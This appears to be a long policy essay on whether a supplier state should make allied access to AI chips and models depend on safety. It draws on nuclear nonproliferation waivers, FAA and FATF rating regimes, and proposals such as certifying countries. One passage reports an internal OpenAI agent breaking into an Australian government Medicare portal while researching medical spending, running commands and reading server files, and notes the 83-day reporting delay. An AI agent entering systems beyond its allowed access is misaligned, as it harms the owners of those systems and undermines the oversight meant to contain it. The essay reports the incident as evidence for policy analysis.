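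Crediting the threat with all 17 decisions would be just as wrong. If ten of the sixteen would have dropped the idea anyway, because a bomb was too expensive or their voters opposed it, American pressure changed seven decisions. Miller tries to separate these effects by comparing more and less dependent states before and after the threat became credible. The comparison is informative, but during the same period exporting countries also tightened their controls together through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and most states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

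In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller concludes from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat can also stop a programme that has already begun, when the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. A supplier therefore gains by stating its conditions early and clearly, since a government that knows what it stands to lose may never start a programme.

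A state can pressure an ally by threatening to withdraw military protection as well as by threatening economic harm. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) uses historians' accounts and original documents to study West Germany between 1954 and 1969. The country hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and had a formal treaty guarantee, but its leaders were still interested in a bomb because they weren't sure the protection would last. In Gerzhoy's account, they gave up only when the United States threatened to withdraw its protection and also promised to maintain it if they complied. The promise mattered as much as the threat because an ally that expects to lose protection anyway has no reason to comply.

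The West German case is not unusual. Miller (2016), reviewing the study in *Article Review 50*, repeats Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 American client states explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. Miller accepts the main finding but asks how much reassurance is enough and why the Germans did not foresee the pressure. On the second question, he tentatively suggests that the United States had not yet earned a reputation for enforcing its policy.

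Other scholars think coercion mattered less than people assume. Alexander Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* compares West Germany, Japan and South Korea and looks more briefly at five other countries. According to a summary by HCSS, a Dutch research centre, Lanoszka found that an ally's economic or technological reliance on the United States did more than coercion to halt or reverse a programme. That is encouraging for a supplier of chips, whose partners rely on it in the same way. But reliance can fade, and Payne's *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (2026) describes the German question as only "seemingly settled" by Bonn's signature of the NPT in 1969.

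A supplier that helps without enough control may also increase the risk of proliferation. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, compared records of the IAEA's technical cooperation, which gives member states equipment and training for peaceful uses, with data on which states sought nuclear weapons. States that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek them. The study found no such link for technical cooperation in general, much of which concerns medicine, farming and water.

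Selection is a problem here too, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has more reason to ask for help with uranium. The help may therefore be partly a result of its plans. Miller also argues, in the later article *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, that a civilian power programme increases a state's technical ability to make weapons but makes a secret effort easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. The two studies are compatible if the kind of help matters. A state whose power reactor runs on imported fuel depends on its supplier, and learning to make fuel reduces that dependence.

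### The waivers for Pakistan, Israel and India

A threat deters only if the target believes it, and the United States repeatedly gave its partners reason for doubt.

President Carter cut off most aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because it was building an enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed President Reagan to waive the aid cutoff for six years, and the United States gave Pakistan a $3.2 billion aid package.

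Congress tried to set a new limit in 1985 with the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so every year until 1989, despite growing evidence to the contrary. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, which stopped most aid and the delivery of F-16 fighters that Pakistan had been paying for. By then Pakistan could build a bomb, and it tested several in 1998.

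The penalty therefore came only when Washington needed Pakistan less, and too late to serve its purpose. Pakistani leaders could reasonably conclude that their usefulness in the war had protected them better than any promise about uranium. The easing of chip controls for the UAE in July 2026 rests on a similar exchange, since officials justified it partly by the UAE's support against Iran.

**Israel.** American scientists visited Israel's reactor at Dimona several times in the 1960s but never found its underground plant for extracting plutonium. Late in the decade, American officials considered selling Israel F-4 Phantom jets only if it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but then sold the jets without that condition. Historians believe that President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding in September 1969 that Israel would neither test a nuclear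 weapon nor declare that it had one, and that the United States would stop pressing it to join the treaty. The American visits to Dimona also ended.

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Congress responded in 1978 by barring major nuclear exports to countries like India unless they put all their nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. India refused. Thirty years later the United States exempted India and persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to do the same, largely because the Bush administration wanted India as a strategic partner in Asia.

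In return for its exemption, India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, repeated its voluntary pledge not to test nuclear weapons and accepted a version of the Additional Protocol. It kept the other eight reactors outside inspection and never joined the NPT. Pakistan sought a similar exemption and failed to get it, but China built more reactors there anyway and defended the sales as part of an older arrangement. When one supplier makes an exception for a partner, it can be harder to object when another supplier does the same.

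On one reading, the United States abandoned its nonproliferation standard when it became inconvenient. Thomas Cavanna, who used declassified archives on India and Pakistan, concludes that leaders of both parties consistently gave nonproliferation a lower priority when it conflicted with other strategic aims. In a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Hal Brands quotes Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, as saying that the Americans still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being."

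Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, use declassified documents and interviews on Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to find that Washington tried to stop all three nuclear programmes. When it failed, it sought smaller concessions, asking the three states not to test, declare or assemble weapons and not to pass nuclear material to others. A review of Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* describes the same deals more critically, as turning a "blind eye" to friendly states so long as they did not test.

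The disagreement arises partly because the concessions look poor compared with the original goal but better compared with an open arms race. Brands thinks American pressure helped keep South Africa from revealing its weapons before it gave them up. Julia Macdonald, another contributor to the forum, seems to reach the fairest conclusion. She grants that Washington tried harder than people thought but suspects that it would have gone further against less valuable countries.

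The quiet limits also held better where the United States could detect a breach. A declaration is public, and seismometers can pick up a nuclear test. Israel has made no declaration, and Pakistan did not test until India had done so. Limits on hidden activity held less well. In 1984 Reagan asked Pakistan to keep its enrichment below 5%, but Pakistan went far beyond that. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

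### Two regimes that did rate allies

Officials in other fields have given poor ratings to some of the same countries without breaking the relationship. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign aviation regulators since 1992. It checks whether the national authority, rather than individual airlines, meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, in areas such as aviation law, trained inspectors, licensing and the correction of known problems. It then rates the authority Category 1 or Category 2.

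If a country falls into Category 2, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. American airlines also cannot sell seats on those carriers' flights under their own flight numbers. The penalty is large enough for airlines to press their government for reform, but does not strand passengers or close routes.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, issues 40 recommendations for combating money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other member countries assess whether a state has the right laws and whether they work. States with serious weaknesses get time to improve before the FATF puts them on its "grey list" for closer monitoring. Its "black list" is for the worst cases, which were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar at the start of 2026.

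The table gives examples of friendly states that the FAA downgraded or the FATF listed, based on the two bodies' announcements.

| State | Relation to the United States | Regime | Downgraded or listed | Restored or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Close partner | FAA | December 2008 | November 2012 |
| India | Partner | FAA | January 2014 | April 2015 |
| Mexico | Major trading partner | FAA | July 2010; May 2021 | December 2010; September 2023 |
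| Thailand | Treaty ally | FAA | December 2015 | April 2025 |
| Iceland | NATO ally | FATF | October 2019 | October 2020 |
| Türkiye | NATO ally | FATF | October 2021 | June 2024 |
| UAE | Partner | FATF | March 2022 | February 2024 |

Israel and India both received aviation downgrades as well as nuclear waivers, so their importance to Washington alone doesn't explain why the aviation rules were applied to them and the nuclear rules were waived. India's downgrade came little more than five years after its nuclear exemption. Part of the explanation is that the stakes were lower in aviation. Israel and Pakistan believed that they needed a bomb to survive, whereas no government thinks that hiring enough flight inspectors would threaten its survival. The design of the ratings also made them easier to accept.

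The criteria were public, and the countries had mostly accepted them through ICAO, so a government could correct a fault without appearing to obey Washington. One of the FAA's concerns about India was a shortage of inspectors, and the Indian cabinet had approved 75 more shortly before the downgrade. Israel passed a new aviation law before it regained Category 1.

Technical staff carried out the assessments, which made it harder to trade a rating for help in a war. Diplomats and ministers complained, but they had to argue about training records and staffing. The same staff also helped countries fix the problems they found. After Mexico's second downgrade, the FAA sent experts under a technical assistance agreement, and Mexico returned to Category 1 after 28 months.

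Each regime also has a defined process for a state to regain good standing. The FATF gives a listed state an action plan and visits the country before taking it off the list. In American nuclear policy, sanctions relief has depended much more on politics. Miller (2019), writing for CNAS, argued that sanctions would remain useful only if relief was prompt and meaningful once a state complied. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, cites Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as a sign of how tempting it is for a president to abandon a commitment made by a president of the other party.

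Both regimes examine rich countries as well as poor ones. ICAO audits the United States, and in 2016 the FATF gave the country its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies. The United States stayed off the grey list because its other results were better, though critics suspect that large financial centres get gentler treatment. Other governments can also make their own judgements about American aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, China and European regulators grounded the model in March 2019 before the FAA did.

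The FATF cannot fine anyone, and banks do much of its enforcement by treating customers from a listed country as riskier. In a 2019 study, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed states were quicker to criminalise terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standards, which she attributed largely to market pressure. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

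These successes have limits. Thailand took more than nine years to regain Category 1, perhaps because its national airline had ended its last American route shortly before the downgrade and so had little to lose. A country can also pass the right laws without changing much in practice. The European Parliament was unconvinced by the UAE's reforms and voted in April 2024 against removing it from the EU's own high-risk list, two months after the FATF had cleared it. The EU removed the UAE from the list in 2025.

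### How far the precedents carry over to AI

Whether a supplier could rate AI programmes in the same way depends on what it wants to check. Chips and frontier models need separate comparisons because they differ on almost every point that mattered in the older regimes.

| Subject of the rules | Can inspectors count it? | Is the standard agreed? | Are there other suppliers? | How fast does it change? |
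|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material and reactors | Yes, by weight and serial number | Mostly, through the IAEA; enrichment is disputed | Yes, including Russia, China, France and South Korea | Over decades |
| Aviation oversight | Partly; staff, licences and records | Yes, through ICAO | None for access to American airports | Over years |
| Financial crime controls | Partly; laws and prosecutions, but not hidden money | Yes, through the FATF | Few for banking in dollars | Over years |
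| AI chips | Yes, with regular inspections | Partly, for security; no safety standard | Few outside China | A new generation every year or two |
| Frontier models | No | No agreed level of danger | Several, including Chinese developers | Over months |

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors know how large a discrepancy in a plutonium inventory matters. Inventories can also reveal stolen chips, but not stolen model weights, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. The nuclear waivers suggest that a supplier would do better to seek promises whose breach it can observe. For example, it could see whether a partner had released a model to the public, but might never learn that a laboratory had trained one in secret.

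When the FAA downgraded Israel's safety rating, it could cite rules that Israel had already accepted. An American official who wanted to downgrade a South Korean or Emirati AI programme would have no such rules to cite. Developers have set their own thresholds, and the network of government institutes has published guidance on testing, but governments have not agreed what test result should stop a release. A poor rating would look like one government's opinion, and the recipient might suspect a commercial motive.

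**Other suppliers.** Ford recalled that American companies had the overwhelming majority of the nuclear market for its first three or four decades, which allowed Washington to set demanding terms. State-backed competitors from Russia, China, France and South Korea then took much of that market, and the possibility of buying from them helped Saudi Arabia resist the gold standard. The United States is still close to its early nuclear dominance in chips, because Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Its position in models is closer to the later nuclear market, because a government that dislikes American terms can download a Chinese model with published weights. That model would usually be weaker, but good enough for many purposes.

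Mexico's second aviation downgrade lasted 28 months, which was tolerable because the skills a good flight inspector needs hardly changed in that time. AI models change faster. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and launched a successor in June. A rating of a particular model, or of a country's performance on a fixed set of tests, could be out of date before the country could appeal.

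The FAA's method offers a partial solution, since it rates the regulator and does not have to keep up with every aircraft. An AI version would check whether a country has an authority with the legal power to demand a model and enough skilled staff to test it, and whether companies must report incidents. The answers would change slowly, and inspectors could find most of them in public records. The countries most likely to ask these questions would have trouble with the first one themselves, because both the British institute and its much smaller American counterpart still depend on developers to submit models voluntarily.

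## The argument for conditioning access on safety, premise by premise

The argument for making access to chips and models depend on safety has five premises:

1. Unsafe AI in one country can harm people in others.
2. The supplier state has something that the recipient state cannot easily replace.
3. The recipient will accept the conditions rather than turn elsewhere.
4. The supplier can check whether the recipient keeps to them.
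5. The gain in safety is worth the cost to the alliance.

The argument depends on all five premises. If the fourth alone were false, for example, the recipient could promise whatever the supplier asked and carry on as before.

### Harm that crosses a border

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

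OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

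OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach is harder to excuse. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed the warning to an inbox for public tip-offs, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Australia's own systems had also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate why.

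The case supports the first premise, since an agent with no hostile purpose entered a foreign government's system. But the supplier harmed the ally, and nothing the United States might have required of Australia would have prevented this, because the fault lay in how an American company ran its own agent. Australians can fairly object to a double standard if the United States asks its partners to test their models while leaving testing voluntary for its own developers.

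This objection shows that the duties should apply in both directions, but not that the standard is wrong. An untested agent in Abu Dhabi or Seoul could do the same to Australia, and Australians would want it tested first. If Washington and Canberra had agreed that developers must notify a named official within 72 hours of discovering such a breach, Australia would have known by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. That would still have been 57 days after the breach, so the agreement would also need to make developers monitor their agents as they run.

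An ally that tries to impose such duties alone may meet resistance. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, but Washington has already criticised the country's ban on social media for children under 16.

The premise is strongest for states that train powerful models or host the data centres that run them. It gives a supplier much less reason to place conditions on a country whose people mainly use American products.

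### What a recipient could use instead

Recipients that want large numbers of advanced chips have no good alternative to American supply. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States can currently supply them at scale, because controls on chipmaking tools limit the number and quality of chips that Chinese firms can make. Huawei's small output relative to Nvidia's supports this claim.

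Huawei also has few AI chips to spare for export. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 that year and that most or all of them would go to Chinese customers. A month earlier, a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a national AI system using 3,000 Huawei chips, but the government retracted the statement a day later. Those 3,000 chips would have been less than a tenth of the 35,000 Nvidia chips that Washington approved for G42 that November.

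Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions how much this advantage is worth. It argues that smaller models are becoming more useful and that countries benefit from AI mainly by spreading it through their economies, which does not always require the largest models or the most advanced chips. This is right about many ordinary uses, such as summarising a hospital's letters, which older hardware can handle. But a government planning a gigawatt campus needs newer hardware, so the supplier has the most influence over the programmes that give other countries most reason for concern.

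The advantage may not last. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls slowed Chinese AI development but also led Beijing to improve its chip manufacturing and build a complete domestic AI industry. If Huawei could eventually export chips in volume, American controls would have helped create an alternative supply that weakens them.

Models are easier to replace. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap may have changed since, and an average is a poor guide to any particular task. A three-month delay hardly matters for translation, but it could matter a lot to an agency looking for software flaws before attackers find them. When Anthropic's newest models became unavailable in June, the European Commission's stated fallback was OpenAI's cyber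 model, not a Chinese one. So for the most sensitive work, the likely substitute for one American model was another, which Washington could also restrict.

Published weights still limit what a supplier can demand, because a recipient that is cut off completely could fall back on the best model it can run itself.

### When a recipient will accept the terms

Suppose access to American chips is worth 100 to a recipient and its best alternative is worth 70. The recipient will accept conditions that reduce the value of access by up to 30. The burdens that reduce it include testers' salaries, delayed releases and the political embarrassment of admitting foreign inspectors. If a better Chinese chip raises the value of the alternative to 85, the limit falls to 15. A recipient that would have accepted conditions that reduce the value of access by 20 will now buy elsewhere.

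Every other demand a supplier makes leaves less room for safety conditions. If access is worth 100 to the recipient and the alternative is worth 70, a supplier that asks for security measures costing the recipient 15 and investments costing it 10 can add safety conditions costing at most 5. American officials have so far used their bargaining power in the Gulf mainly on security and investment, which may leave less room for safety than the recipients' dependence suggests.

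The example also assumes that the supplier would refuse to sell if the recipient rejected its conditions. This may not hold, because the supplier also loses by refusing. Suppose a sale is worth 40 to the supplier, and it expects an unsafe programme to cause it harm worth 25. Selling without conditions leaves it 15 better off than refusing, so it would do better to sell anyway. A recipient that works this out can reject all conditions, however poor its alternative.

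The table varies the harm and the recipient's response, with the sale still worth 40.

| Situation | Supplier's result if it sells without conditions | Supplier's result if it refuses | Is the threat believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm of 25 | +15 | 0 | No |
| Expected harm of 50 | −10 | 0 | Yes |
| Expected harm of 50; recipient retaliates at a cost of 20 | −10 | −20 | No |
| Expected harm of 50; recipient buys elsewhere and still causes harm of 15 | −10 | −15 | No |

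Retaliation is a real possibility. The Asia Society describes how Beijing's licensing of rare earths and other critical minerals has turned export controls into a contest in which each side can hurt the other. Allies in the chip supply chain could retaliate too.

A supplier can make its threat more believable by considering the effect on other buyers. In the first row of the table, if giving in to one recipient led others to reject their conditions and the supplier lost 20 as a result, selling would leave it 5 worse off and refusing would become the better choice. Public rules help because everyone can see when the supplier makes an exception. Smaller penalties also help, since a supplier that would never cancel a whole programme might well delay one shipment.

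The default also affects who has to act. In *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, Dent and Rumley compare a presumption of approval for buyers that give certain assurances with a presumption of denial for buyers without safeguards. They expect many in the Gulf to welcome the first, but warn that assurances would not remove the risk to American technology. Under a presumption of denial, a recipient that does nothing gets no chips, so the supplier doesn't have to make a new and difficult decision to refuse.

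### How checking limits what a supplier can ask

A recipient can also accept the conditions and then break them. Suppose again that access is worth 100 and the alternative 70, and that complying reduces the value of access by 20. A recipient that complies gets 80. One that cheats gets 100 if the supplier doesn't find out, and 70 if the supplier does and withdraws access. If the chance of being caught is 40%, cheating is worth 88 on average, which is more than the 80 from complying.

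The chance that the supplier both detects a breach and acts on it would have to be at least two-thirds to make compliance worthwhile. At 40%, the supplier could ask for conditions costing at most 12, which is 40% of the 30 that access adds. A habit of granting waivers lowers this chance, so it weakens conditions in the same way as poor inspection.

Washington's terms for the chips it has offered China show that conditions can be much stricter on paper than in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that the terms require customer checks, restrict resale and limit total shipments to half of equivalent sales in the United States. But buyers can move the chips after import or hide behind shell companies, and China's policy of joining military and civilian development makes it harder to distinguish the two.

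Enforcement could also fall short in friendlier countries. When the 2025 Gulf agreements were announced, CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on Europe, doubted that the UAE would follow any security rules and described the American agency responsible for them as understaffed and underfunded. Safety conditions would add to the agency's work, and export officials have little experience testing models.

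The supplier can respond by asking for measures that are easy to observe. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents costs little and is public, as is a regulator's power to demand a model for testing. The recipient could still leave the law unenforced, but outsiders would notice if a country with a large AI programme reported no incidents year after year. Conditions on how a laboratory trains an unreleased model offer more protection in principle, but the supplier would rarely know whether the recipient had met them.

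### Whether the safety is worth the friction

The fifth premise is the hardest to test, because when a condition works, the accident it prevents cannot be observed. *Export Controls*, a commentary that a former official wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how arguments about controls descend into "the world of 'could'". Supporters of tighter controls warn that an export could cause a security problem. Opponents reply that the chance is close to zero, but they often lose because they cannot say that it is zero.

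The same thing could easily happen with safety conditions. Suppose an accident in a partner's AI programme would do 300 units of harm, and a condition on that programme does the alliance 2 units of harm a year through delay and resentment. If the chance of an accident is 1% a year, the expected harm is 3 units a year, and the condition has to remove at least two-thirds of the risk to be worthwhile. If the chance is 3%, the expected harm is 9 units a year, and removing a little over a fifth of the risk is enough. Nobody can yet estimate these chances well enough to tell 1% from 3%.

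The uncertainty hardly matters for a condition that imposes little burden. An incident-reporting duty with a burden on the alliance of only 0.1 a year would be worthwhile if it removed about 3% of the risk in the first case or 1% in the second. The premise is therefore easy to defend for incident reports and shared test results, but much harder to defend for a general cut-off like the one in June, which places a far greater burden on allies.

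### Certifying countries instead of companies

The fullest design for conditioning access on safety comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries whose regulation of AI met a common minimum standard, and leave the regulation of companies to national authorities. The FAA and the FATF assess national authorities in a similar way, but under this proposal trade in AI would depend on the assessment.

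Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries. A government could still refuse exports to a certified country on other grounds.

In a stricter version, a state would have to write both trade bans into its own law to be certified. Governments usually prefer someone else to bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, so international penalties are often weak. Under the stricter version, the penalty would apply automatically, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

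As one possible standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that each country license three things:

- the development and release of models trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ operations
- the companies that train such models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies

Those numbers would need regular revision, as the proposal acknowledges for the first number. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, each performing a typical 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. A threshold that covered only a few models in 2023 would now cover a medium-sized company's training run.

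Smaller states could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them while keeping the power to impose legal penalties. This would suit a country such as Saudi Arabia, which is building large data centres but has no AI institute in the international network. It would also lower the cost of compliance, making recipients more likely to accept the safety conditions.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their proposal. The established nuclear powers share an interest in stopping others from getting the bomb, whereas the leading AI states compete with one another and might use inspections to learn about rival laboratories. The proposal reduces this danger by leaving inspections to national regulators, but the people who write the standards would still need to understand the most advanced methods and could leak them. A state could recommend a standard without revealing the technical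 reasons, much as governments give nuclear inspectors intelligence without naming the source, but other states would then have less reason to adopt it.

The stricter version could also collapse if a major market left. If the United States withdrew, the remaining states would have to stop buying American models or abandon the rule, and most would probably abandon it. The import ban would be hard to enforce in any case, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part.

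The United States might itself fail certification on these criteria, since its federal government does not license frontier models. It would have to regulate its own developers before it could exclude anyone else's. This requirement would remove the double standard but makes American support unlikely.

According to a summary of the proposal, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. The existing civilian rules have the same gap. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a few major players and a partial agreement on standards. A small group of allies could agree faster and would trust one another with more information, but states outside it would have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate.

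### Better terms for safer chips

A more modest approach attaches the conditions to the chip. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal on rebuilding.tech by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, starts from the Diffusion Rule's allowance of about 1,700 H100s a year for each company. It would cut the limit to 200 in countries where Burga sees a greater risk of smuggling, including India, Malaysia and Singapore, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features.

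A chip could qualify if officials could regularly confirm its location, or if its performance dropped sharply when someone moved it to a banned country or used it for a banned purpose. Either feature would have to resist tampering. Chipmakers would have to prove that their designs worked, which would spare BIS a task it lacks the staff and money to do.

Burga's version tightens controls on ordinary chips without relaxing any others. This limits the damage if someone defeats the safeguards, because the exporter will have sent no more chips than the old rule allowed. But the lower limit would not stop a determined smuggler, who would need 85 shell companies instead of ten to get 17,000 chips. At $5,000 each, the additional 75 would cost $375,000, while the chips would be worth about $425 million at Burga's prices. The limit would help mainly because 85 buyers are more likely than ten to attract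 attention.

Burga also mentions the opposite approach, in which the government relaxes existing limits for more secure chips. This is appealing partly because, as CNAS reasons, export controls are hard to target when officials cannot reliably track chips after sale, so better information could allow narrower restrictions. Relaxing the rules would also give partners something to gain, which would make the policy easier to present to an ally. But if the safeguards failed, more chips would be in the wrong hands than before. Burga rules out using either version to send more chips to China or Russia, whose governments have the resources to break the safeguards.

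BIS has since repealed the Diffusion Rule, so it would have to write the idea into its newer controls. Even then, it would be rewarding chipmakers for building secure hardware, not recipients for testing their models. A version that rewarded safety might grant larger licences, or grant them faster, to countries whose AI regulators do well in an assessment like the FAA's.

### Selling widely, denying or bargaining

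Governments have simpler options than conditional access. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, identify three aims that the rule tried to balance: controlling advanced technology, promoting American products, and gaining leverage for deals with individual countries. A government that pursued only one of these aims would deny its technology to others, sell it widely, or bargain with it.

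The case for selling widely is stronger than supporters of conditions often admit. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a larger American share of the world market might deny China the scale it needs to compete. The American Security Project adds that broad controls ceded influence over AI in the Middle East to China, whose systems could allow Beijing to conduct surveillance there. Selling widely could also improve safety, because a country that uses American models through American servers gets the developer's safeguards and updates, while one that downloads a Chinese model can remove any safeguards the model has.

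Selling widely may even preserve the supplier's bargaining power, because a Chinese rival with few foreign customers will take longer to offer a good alternative. But the supplier must use that power to gain any safety from it, and chips are hard to recover once delivered. The Council on Foreign Relations also warns of smuggling and misuse by authoritarian governments.

Denial makes most sense for a rival that the supplier cannot trust or inspect, especially when the harm would be permanent, as with stolen weights. The supplier does not have to check promises, though it still has to stop smuggling. But refusing a state whatever it does gives it no reason to improve its safety practices and encourages it to build its own chips. Denial is a poor way to treat an ally, which may be willing to improve if it knows what the supplier wants.

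Bargaining suits partners, such as the Gulf states, that need the technology and have something to offer, but the supplier may ask for the wrong things. Lawfare argues that Washington should use its position to win concessions and direct Gulf money towards American priorities. By contrast, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, judge the agreements by whether the United States used its considerable leverage to reduce risk. By that measure, a deal that attracts heavy investment can still be a bad one.

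### The recipients' case

Recipients can object even to well-chosen conditions. A government answers to its own people for the risks it lets companies take, and it may reasonably weigh them differently from Washington. If it has to follow another state's rules to keep its data centres supplied, its citizens live under standards set by officials they did not elect and cannot remove. Australians, for example, can vote against a government whose AI law they dislike, but they have no vote on American export rules.

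Supporters of conditional access usually reply that sovereignty also includes the right not to sell, and that the recipient is free to refuse the conditions. Both points are true, but the freedom to refuse is worth little without a good alternative, and the argument for conditional access assumes that the recipient lacks one. A supplier who relies on that assumption cannot also treat the recipient's consent as a full answer to the sovereignty objection.

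A better reply is to give recipients a say in the terms. The design by Trager and colleagues does this in part by giving countries without frontier developers a place on the governing board and letting each country choose how to meet the common standard. Recipients would also need enough notice to comply and a way to challenge findings against them. The United States has often provided neither. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule within four months of issuing it, and in 2026 it told companies about duties it said had existed since 2023.

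American legislators have shown some awareness of the problem. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft American bill on chip security features that does not require a kill switch and bars any feature that could disable a chip without due process. These limits should reassure an American company more than a foreign government, which would still want to know whether it could take part in that process and whether its chips would keep working during it.

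## Safety help without conditions, for partners and rivals

A government can also help another state make its AI safer and ask for nothing in return. It might publish a test for dangerous capabilities, warn of a flaw or train foreign inspectors, regardless of how the recipient handles surveillance, smuggling or its earlier promises. The government giving help may do so out of self-interest, since an accident abroad could harm its own country too.

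Safety help without conditions is the main option towards a rival when the supplier refuses to sell it the technology. A supplier can press a partner to test its models by threatening to withhold the next shipment of chips, but that threat means little to a government that expects no shipment. The United States still offers China some chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could license. He added that they had ordered few while they tried to build their own supply. A supplier can attach few conditions to something the buyer hardly wants. Inspecting Chinese training runs would require an agreement, and much of the necessary equipment does not exist yet.

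Even when safety help comes without conditions, the giver has to decide what to share. It cannot take back a method it has explained the way it can stop a shipment of chips, so it has to consider the worst use the recipient could make of each method before sharing it.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

The closest precedent is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without entering the right code, and later versions disable it after too many wrong attempts. A PAL protects against a thief or a rogue officer, while separate safety features are meant to keep the weapon from exploding in a fire.

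The United States adopted permissive action links (PALs), the locks on its nuclear weapons, because of concern about control of the weapons it kept in allied countries. Around 1960 a congressional delegation visiting Europe found American nuclear bombs loaded on the aircraft of NATO partners, with little more than an American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in NATO countries. His administration also had to consider whether the Soviet Union should know about them, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could start a war as easily as an American one.

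In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares that decision with three later ones. He asks why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology in some cases but withheld it in others, when it had reason to fear an accident or theft in all of them.

Between 1961 and 1963 the United States shared the idea of the permissive action link (PAL), a lock for nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described PALs in a public speech in December 1962, partly so that Moscow would hear about them. Early PALs were fairly simple combination locks, so a competent Soviet engineer who understood the principle could design one without further help.

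By the 1990s, when American officials considered China's needs, permissive action links (PALs) had become much more complex and could no longer be shared through a speech alone. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, power and security that was "eager to learn". The two countries' weapons laboratories began working together in the mid-1990s, mainly on protecting and accounting for nuclear material. The work ended amid accusations, published by a congressional committee in 1999, that China had stolen American warhead designs, and the United States never shared PALs with China.

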